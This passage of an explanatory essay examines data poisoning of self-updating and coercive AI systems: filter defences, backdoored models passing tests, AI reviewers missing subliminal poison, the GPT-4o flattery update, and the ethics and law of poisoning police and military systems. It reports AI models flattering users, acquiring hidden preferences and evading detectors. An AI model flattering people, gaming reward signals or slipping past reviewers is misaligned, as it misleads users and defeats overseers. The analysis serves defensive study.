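Gradual poisoning can pass this check one record at a time. In the station, with a step of 0.001 and a distance $r$ of 40 seconds, one poisoned track raises the alarm threshold by 0.04 seconds, which changes the classification of hardly any trusted tracks. Testing a whole day's tracks together would help only if the trusted set contained halts close to the threshold. The check also can't reveal damage to cases missing from the trusted set, such as a phrase that became a code word last week.

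Trusted data also go out of date. If the station puts up its departure board after the operator has collected the trusted data, training on honest tracks of people reading the board may lower accuracy on that data, and the check will discard those tracks. Someone then has to collect and label new examples, which brings back some of the work that automatic retraining saves. Checks on finished models often need trusted data too. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes defences used after training as relying on a small clean dataset and full access to the model.

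A newer method estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour, whatever the example appears to be about. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it on subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a liking for an animal from number sequences that another model wrote. A filter that reads the numbers detects nothing wrong with them.

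The method worked well for one model when the trait was a liking for dogs. Training on only the 30 per cent of sequences it ranked highest produced the full effect, while training on only low-ranked ones removed the effect. The method separated the data much less clearly when the animal was an elephant, and in another model, ranking whole sequences was almost useless for most animals. The team found no consistent explanation for the differences. The method also requires knowing which behaviour to look for. Weckbecker and colleagues knew which animal to ask about, but an operator who didn't suspect a problem with the east stairs wouldn't know to ask about long halts there.

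### Four defences in online learning

Filters also discard honest data, which can slow learning enough to help the poisoner. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied this trade-off for simple models that sort examples into two classes. They analysed four defences:

| Defence | What the learner accepts | What an attacker can do in theory |
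|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Any example whose measurements are small enough overall | Always reach a chosen model quickly |
| Labelling oracle | Examples of limited size that somebody else has labelled | Anything from quick success to certain failure, depending on the labels |
| Distance to average | Examples close to the average of their class | Succeed quickly if the filter is loose, and fail against some strict ones |
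| Slab | Examples close to that average along the line between the two classes | Much the same, but more filter settings block the attack |

The last two defences compute their averages from clean data that the poisoner can't touch. The slab filter gives an example $x$ with label $y$ the score

$$\left|(\mu_+-\mu_-)\cdot(x-\mu_y)\right|$$

and rejects it if the score is too high. Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two classes, and $\mu_y$ is the average of the example's own class. Only deviations along the line between the classes count. If usual and unusual tracks differ in halting time but not in walking speed, the filter ignores speed and concentrates on halting time.

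Both kinds of attacker come from Wang and Chaudhuri's earlier work, but their powers have changed. The semi-online attacker can now insert examples anywhere in the stream to make the final model match a chosen target. The fully online attacker, who wants the model to make mistakes throughout the stream, no longer knows the future data and can insert examples only at fixed moments. Resisters are more like the fully online attacker, although they would know even less.

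A size limit is always weak against the semi-online attacker, because getting ten times closer to the target model takes only a fixed number of extra examples, however close the attacker already is. The labelling oracle is the closest match for a coercive system, because the targets supply the behaviour and somebody else labels it. If the labels never move the model in the direction the attackers want, no number of examples will get it there. Wang and colleagues did not test this defence experimentally, the only one they left out, because they lacked suitable labelling functions.

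For the fully online attacker, the result also depends on how easy the learning problem is, since honest data keep correcting the model. Wang and colleagues show this with two extreme cases, in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten honest ones and the learner's only check is a size limit. In one, each example is a single measurement whose sign gives the right answer, so every honest example contains everything the model needs to learn. The attacker can then cause errors on at most 10 per cent of the honest examples.

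The other case has 10,000 measurements, and each honest example provides information about only one of them, so each measurement comes up on average once in 10,000 honest examples. Over that same stretch, the model also receives 1,000 poisoned examples, each of which can shift all the measurements slightly. The attacker can almost certainly make the model wrong on at least half of the first million honest examples, which is no better than guessing.

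Experiments with real data showed a similar pattern when a tenth of the stream was poisoned. Errors were lowest for medical records, which had nine measurements each, and highest for film reviews, which had 100. With weak defences, the attacker could cause more errors on the reviews than there were poisoned examples. Pictures had 784 measurements each but fell in between, probably because they were all centred and similar in size, so errors don't depend only on the number of measurements.

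The slab filter did best overall. In theory, it could block the semi-online attacker while still accepting 70 to 80 per cent of honest examples. Yet Koh and colleagues had beaten a slab filter using 3 per cent poison. Their filter was looser, removing only 5 per cent of each class, and they computed its averages from data that included the poison. Their attacker also had an easier task, because it only had to raise the error rate, whereas Wang and colleagues' semi-online attacker tried to reverse the model.

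In most of the fully online tests, the best settings accepted 70 or 90 per cent of honest examples. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let in too much poison. In the station, a filter that discards 10 to 30 per cent of honest tracks would mostly discard those of people who move unusually, such as people using crutches. It would also discard many of the first tracks to reflect a change in the station, which the detector most needs in order to adapt.

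### Good test results and the GPT-4o update

A test before release can catch poisoning only if it covers whatever the poison changed. The language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned wrote normally until the trigger appeared, so a test without the trigger would have found nothing. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on poisoned medical data scored much like versions trained on clean data in three standard tests of medical knowledge. Most scores differed by less than four percentage points, although one was 6.5 points lower after poisoning.

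A release can pass its tests and still go wrong without any poisoning. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

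Before the launch, the automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users.

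OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test and trial results against a few testers' unease. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was to overrule the testers on the basis of the tests and trials. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

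The user trial was a weak check because it used the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. A model that had learned to win approval therefore did well in the trial. A police force would have the same problem if it trained its software on officers' decisions and then tested it by asking whether officers agreed with the alarms.

People reviewed this release, but an automatic process with the same tests would also have released the update, and without the testers' warning. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over such judgements even when the figures look good.

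### What people can check

People can't review everything a self-updating system learns from. At ten seconds per track, checking the station's 50,000 daily tracks would take about 139 hours, so staff would have to check a sample. If 100 of those tracks were poisoned, a random sample of 500 would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The reviewer would still have to distinguish it from ordinary tracks with long halts.

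There is little evidence on how well people recognise poisoned data. Koh and colleagues studied settings with too much data for anyone to inspect. They note that a human expert might still find their poisoned examples odd, since a list of word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. More recent poisoned examples can look entirely ordinary.

Human reviewers are more useful when they look beyond the records. If halts at the east stairs get longer every week, a reviewer can walk over and see whether there is a new departure board. Hu and Duan's theory offers no guarantee in this case, but it applies to a learner that has only its data, and the reviewer can also see the stairs in person.

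People can also question the measure itself. OpenAI's testers did so, as did Cursor's engineers when they noticed in monitoring that Composer was avoiding edits. People can also halt a release because something seems wrong, even if they can't yet say what. Software can halt a release too, for instance when false alarms exceed a limit, but only for reasons somebody thought of beforehand.

These advantages depend on how the operator organises the review. The analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations had little time to question them. Reviewers also need to be able to report bad news. OpenAI's testers were only overruled, but an analyst in a secret police force who reports that the software has been wrong for a month may be accusing a superior. If Farrell and his colleagues are right about how officials treat figures their careers depend on, some analysts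 will approve the update and keep quiet.

### AI reviewers that read every record

An operator could instead have an AI model read every record. The model could recognise meaning that a statistical filter misses. Some good evidence for this approach comes from chatbots that learn during a conversation.

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, studied a design in which a model trains on each message a user sends, keeps the changes until the conversation ends and then discards them. They wrote 100 series of messages, each leading up to a harmful request that the model should refuse. They ran each series on four open models, with learning switched on and off. With learning on, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled was 13 percentage points higher on average. Most of the increase disappeared when the models trained on harmless or unrelated text instead,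 so the increase came largely from what the models had learned from the messages.

A separate AI model that screened each message for unsafe content flagged all 100 series of messages before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh message. After the model had learned, a second safeguard, an existing detector, checked whether the updates had made a fixed set of 100 harmful answers more likely. On the model Qwen3-8B, this detector flagged none of the 100 attacks, 73 of which succeeded.

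The detector looked for a general shift towards harmful answers, but each attack mainly affected the model's response to its own final request. When Feng and colleagues also applied the detector to each update separately, it flagged 80 per cent of the attacks, but also 81 per cent of 400 ordinary conversations. They did not report a comparable false-alarm rate for the screening, which matters because a screen that stops many ordinary users would be hard to keep in service.

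Screening worked well here partly because the messages were openly harmful. By the time it raised an alarm, the model had usually trained on several of them. This does little harm if the changes disappear when the conversation ends, but in a shared model, the operator would also have to undo the earlier updates.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested AI reviewers on poisoned training data with no visibly harmful content. The data consisted of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, but training on it gave a model a hidden liking for a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. As a comparison, they gave their reviewer, a GPT-5.1 model, poisoned data from earlier research. It caught every poisoned example, including a set that a word-frequency filter had missed completely. It caught less than 6 per cent of the new poisoned examples, even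 when they told it how the poison worked and which subject to look for.

That figure understates the reviewer's ability, because the team had already used the same model to remove any answer in which it detected the hidden preference. More importantly, the remaining answers still passed on the preference. After training on the Reagan data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named him as a favourite in 80 per cent of answers to suitable questions. Removing everything the fully informed reviewer flagged reduced this to 64 per cent, and having another model reword every answer reduced it to 60 per cent. Rewording helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, where the rate fell from 78 to 24 per cent.

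Questioning the finished model sometimes worked better than reading its training data. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean one. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Resisters would find this kind of poison hard to use because its effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. In most of the experiments, every training example was poisoned. A company selling training data to a coercive operator could supply a large share, but a few hundred citizens could not. Still, the AI reviewers would have the same difficulty with resisters' data. A long halt or a post about noodles contains nothing suspicious, so reading every record may not help.

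### Reviewers that learn from the same data

Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss one poisoned record in five. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only one in 25. If they miss the same records, together they will still miss one in five, and the operator may trust the result more because both reviewers agreed.

A reviewer trained on the same corrupted data as the model could easily share its blind spot. In the station, a reviewer that learned from the last month of tracks would also classify the longer halts as normal. Meta's held-back test sets had the same weakness.

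No experiment seems to have directly tested a reviewer and a model that learn from the same poisoned data. The closest evidence concerns models that rewrite data for other models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that a model with a preference for an animal could pass it on to another model by paraphrasing the text that model was trained on, even when the text contradicted the preference. For dolphins, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points with unrelated text and 18 with contradictory text. An operator that uses a copy of its own model to clean or label new data might therefore pass on the copy's faults, and checking the data's content might not reveal them.

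Both models in these experiments were versions of the same model, and results for different models have been mixed. Draganov and colleagues found that their poison carried over between models from different companies, so buying the reviewer from another supplier may not be enough. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where the data came from and examining the model that produced it.

An operator could also keep the reviewer fixed, so that new poison can't change it. But a fixed reviewer goes out of date, just as trusted data do. It would not detect that "going for noodles" had come to mean a protest, and if the operator retrained it on recent posts, it would learn from the posts it was supposed to check. A human censor might learn the new meaning from a colleague.

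## Who is harmed when a coercive system is corrupted

Poisoned data that gets past an operator's checks makes the system wrong more often, but the operator may not be the one harmed. A dissident benefits if the police overlook them, but a false alarm that sends the police after someone harmless may hurt that person far more than it hurts the police. Whether corrupting a coercive system helps anybody therefore depends on which errors the corruption adds and how the operator acts on an alarm.

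### The calibration dilemma

A regime's system for detecting threats usually gives each person a score and flags everyone above a threshold. A threat is anyone the regime regards as one, which could include a journalist or a strike leader. Some harmless people score high and some threats score low, so any threshold will produce mistakes. A low threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless people, whose anger may turn against the regime. A high threshold flags fewer harmless people but leaves more opponents free to organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

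The dilemma is hard to escape because threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. If that accuracy holds for threats and non-threats alike, the system will catch about ten threats but also flag about 10,000 other people. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is then a threat. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure here, since a system that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.999 per cent of people.

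Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the case when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Software that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would flag only about 100 harmless people, few enough for a police force to check by hand. The operator could also flag fewer harmless people by raising the threshold. If the scores of harmless people and threats follow bell curves of the same width, the 99 per cent system could be limited to flagging 100 harmless people and still catch about eight of the ten threats. Under the same limit, a system that was right only 90 per cent of the time before the threshold was raised would catch about one.

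So the dilemma is mild for an excellent system but severe for a mediocre one. Anastasopoulos and Lian give other reasons to expect real systems to stay mediocre at this task. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and officials and frightened citizens distort its training data, which is the authoritarian data problem.

### More false alarms, or a blind spot

Poisoning could make the 99 per cent system flag 3 per cent of harmless people instead of 1 per cent, or it could create a blind spot that halves the number of threats caught.

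| System | Threats caught | Threats missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | about 10 | almost none | about 10,000 |
| More false alarms | about 10 | almost none | about 30,000 |
| Blind spot | about 5 | about 5 | about 10,000 |

The extra false alarms put 20,000 more people under suspicion and free none of the ten. The blind spot protects five people and adds no new suspects. Resisters who care about bystanders should therefore prefer a blind spot, even though visibly breaking the system might seem like a bigger success.

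A blind spot can still harm people, because some of the five might be planning violence. If the station detector learns to ignore people who linger at the east stairs, it will also miss a pickpocket waiting there.

Resisters may also be unable to create missed detections without creating false alarms. In the station, shifting the boundary far enough to hide very long halts could also make the detector flag commuters who don't stop at all. Similarly, a Fawkes cloak makes a face recognition model identify its user as somebody else, and if that somebody is a real person, the police may go looking for that person.

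### When errors weaken the operator

False alarms seriously hurt the operator if officers must investigate each one before they act. Suppose the police can investigate 10,000 people a month. With the original system, they can check nearly everyone it flags. With 30,000 false alarms and no way to tell which cases are more urgent, they will reach only a third of the flagged people that month, including three or four of the ten threats. The extra alarms protect more people than the blind spot did, at least for that month, but they also put another 20,000 people under suspicion. If the scores still rank real threats near the top, the police can start there, and the false alarms do much less damage.

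The operator could also raise the threshold to stop the extra alarms, but would then miss more threats. In China, such adjustments may involve the state as well as the company. Since March 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, platforms whose recommendation systems can affect public opinion have had to file details of those systems in a national registry and update the filings when the systems change. Major updates can trigger a security review.

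If punishment is automatic, no queue of flagged people forms. A system that confines everyone it flags would confine 30,000 harmless people instead of 10,000, and still confine the ten threats. The extra errors would not harm the operator until the people wrongly confined found a way to penalize it.

China's health codes worked much like this. The screening was so sensitive that it wrongly gave some people red codes, and they went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. Henan officials also reportedly turned bank customers' codes red, which gave the public another reason to distrust the system.

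Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that these grievances contributed to the protests of late 2022. In October, banners attacking the surveillance state appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge, and in November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, though it still detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this pattern, in which the state tightens control around sensitive moments, then abruptly loosens it and repairs the damage with propaganda.

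The episode suggests that errors can weaken an operator, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the government giving way. Lockdowns would have angered people even if every code had been correct, and the economy was under strain. The government also gave way only after nearly three years, during which the mistakes harmed the public.

In Iran, errors and gaps in surveillance mattered less to the outcome. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair and bodies. Many women continued to defy the law. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since 1979. The cameras could not prevent the protests, but the regime survived. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to extreme violence, including the use of live ammunition and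 foreign Shia militias, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

They don't report that anyone poisoned the cameras, or suggest that the cameras' failure led to the killings. But soldiers can fire into a crowd without knowing who is in it, so resisters who corrupted such a government's software would leave it with its most dangerous means of repression. The government might also punish people more widely if it could no longer pick out the organisers, though this is conjecture.

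Errors might also reduce people's fear of the system. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that many people obey because they believe the state sees more than it does. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. They expect the bluff to stop working once people see the software fail, and cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes.

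That research is a weak guide to life under surveillance, because someone in front of a police camera can't choose to ignore the system's output. People's reactions probably also depend on the kind of mistake. They may become bolder if they see the cameras miss a protester. Seeing a careful neighbour arrested by mistake may convince them that obedience won't protect them, as Anastasopoulos and Lian expect, but it may also make them more frightened.

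### Poisoning as civil disobedience

Tanner, Vered and Cadman, researchers at Monash University in Australia, defend some data poisoning in an article for the Conversation, which Stuff republished as *In the face of rampant AI* (2026). They compare it to earlier sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls and farm labourers who broke machinery, and to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus. They argue that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience, even if it is illegal, when AI companies act with the state's approval in ways that damage people's privacy, safety or work. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience helps keep a constitutional system stable.

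Their article is about generative AI, but its reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a system that can send people to prison. Other writers have defended resistance on grounds that fit such systems better. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023) study "technologies of resistance", which are meant to return control to people subject to data collection and algorithmic decisions. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication and digital media, compares poisoning to the make-up patterns that artists devised against face recognition after it was used to profile legitimate protesters. He suggests treating poisoning as an answer to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users".

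But make-up is a form of evasion and affects only its wearer, whereas successful poisoning changes how the system treats everybody. Self-defence is a good argument for wearing make-up, but a weaker one for an attack that puts under suspicion 20,000 strangers who never agreed to the risk.

The operator is partly responsible for what it does with a false alarm, since nobody forces a police officer to arrest an innocent person. But resisters who know that the police will arrest whoever the software flags can foresee the harm, so they share the blame. They have a better defence if they try to create a blind spot rather than false alarms, or if the system only delays people instead of locking them up.

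Secrecy also makes it harder to call poisoning civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice in a nearly just society. Rosa Parks acted openly and was arrested for it. Poisoners usually have to hide what they did, because an operator that finds out can remove their data.

Secrecy is easy to excuse under a dictatorship, where an open appeal may achieve nothing and lead to prison. Rawls accepted that more militant resistance can be justified in some circumstances, although he did not work out when. Secretly poisoning a police system is resistance of that kind, so it needs a different justification from a bus boycott. Secrecy also harms bystanders, because someone whom a poisoned system wrongly flags can't find out why, object to the plan or hold the people behind it accountable.

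Tanner, Vered and Cadman raise the objection that people trust AI systems too much. Users may continue to rely on a model after poisoning has made it worse, so the poisoners could add to the harm they are protesting against. This objection applies to campaigns such as Poison Fountain because they target general-purpose models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) also warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage".

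In a coercive system, the people who trust the software too much may be police officers. Lavender's analysts, for example, were hurried and probably would not have noticed if poisoning had made its recommendations worse.

People with other aims can use the same methods. Poisoned medical models can still do well on standard tests, so a saboteur could harm a hospital's patients through a model that appears to work. If a platform uses one filter to find both political posts and fraud, swindlers could train it to miss their messages using the same methods as protesters.

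The Australian Federal Police is also helping to develop a poisoning tool, according to its *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*. The tool alters pictures so that criminals find it harder to make child-abuse images and deepfakes with AI. Few people would object to that use. Whether poisoning is justified thus depends on the system, who bears the errors and what the alternatives are.

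### The law

The law on poisoning by individuals is unclear. As the Stuff article points out, they may face criminal penalties under American or British laws on computer fraud and misuse. Interfering with a model would probably also breach an AI company's terms of service.

Whether these rules apply may depend on how the poison gets into the system. Someone who uploads altered pictures has usually accepted a platform's terms, while a passenger who waits at the east stairs has accepted none and hasn't touched a computer. A prosecutor might still argue that the passenger intended to damage one. A repressive state could also charge resisters with obstructing the police or endangering public order, so an unclear computer-misuse law would give them little protection.

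The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with poisoning mainly by requiring developers to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect it. The duty doesn't depend on the poisoner's motives, so where it applies, the supplier of a police system would have to guard against protesters as well as criminals. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, which leaves out some of the most coercive systems.

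People can sometimes challenge a system in court instead of corrupting it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023, he won a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. A court order can restrict a system without putting bystanders under suspicion, but only if the government obeys it. Russia had stopped recognising the court in September 2022, so the precedent is more useful to people in other countries.

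### Data poisoning in war

Governments could also poison each other's systems. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute at West Point, 2025) that American agencies should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI during peacetime. An enemy drone might then misidentify American vehicles in a later war.

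Conti would authorise these operations under Title 50, the part of American law that covers covert action. It requires the president's formal approval and notice to Congress. He would also have planners follow the principles of the law of war, although he accepts that these don't bind them outside armed conflict. Planners would aim only at military systems, weigh the likely harm to civilians and require a concrete military advantage. A secret group of resisters has no comparable procedure, and nobody outside it reviews its choice of target.

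Conti expects the best results from an engineer working inside the adversary's AI programme, though this is the riskiest method. Such an engineer would have far more control over the data and labels than outside resisters do.

Conti admits that the strategy has serious risks. Adversaries could retaliate, and the United States is particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might also keep using a corrupted system if it still destroyed things. Conti counts this as a partial success, because the system would delay, misfire or make its users hesitate. But a misfire could kill civilians living near the target, and the adversary might then blame the United States, especially if it had found signs of tampering. Conti concludes that protecting American soldiers justifies the operations, provided they have legal authority and ethical oversight.

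Samuel White, who studies peace and security at the National University of Singapore, is more worried that corrupted data will spread. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he compares poisoning data with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, which has limited consequences for civilians. Data, however, pass between military and civilian users, so poison intended for a targeting system may reach a medical or humanitarian one, and it can be very hard to remove from a trained model.

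White also argues that the law of war wouldn't cover most data poisoning by states. Once an armed conflict has begun, a poisoning operation may count as an attack if the attacker can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage. But states would mostly poison data before a conflict, and the law doesn't apply retroactively to a peacetime act whose harm appears later. Human rights law fills only part of this gap.

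White's proposed remedy is the Martens Clause, an 1899 principle that people keep some basic protection in cases the treaties on war don't cover. Lawyers usually apply it only in armed conflict, and White concedes that it wouldn't supply detailed rules. It would direct attention to whether the harm was foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the system and whether anyone could reverse the damage. Resisters could usefully ask the same questions. Corrupting a detector that serves one station and learns only from that station's cameras would carry fewer risks than corrupting a dataset that hospitals also use.

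Lawyers also disagree about whether data can be a lawful target. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that some can, and gives the example of a digital weapons log. Civilian data are a harder case. An adversary might use a commercial database to find soldiers and their families, which could make the database a military objective even though most people in it are civilians.

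In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) describe how military software comes to depend on civilian data. Armies increasingly use AI to help choose targets and plan operations. These systems generally work better with more data, which creates pressure to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. Combining them gives an adversary more places to insert false information. In an excerpt republished under the same title by Homeland Security News Wire, they warn that a state may mean only to fool a targeting system but cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation.

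Combining data can lead to dangerous mistakes even without an attacker. Bresnick and Probasco report that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to intercepted signals and public data. They cite the case as an example of the risks of combining sources and do not attribute the error to poisoning.

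IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that corrupt data can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a person formally makes the decision. Language models also have both civilian and military uses. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pentagon has adopted commercial models, which learn partly from public text. A state that poisoned public text to mislead American officers could therefore also corrupt the answers that the same companies' models give to everyone else.
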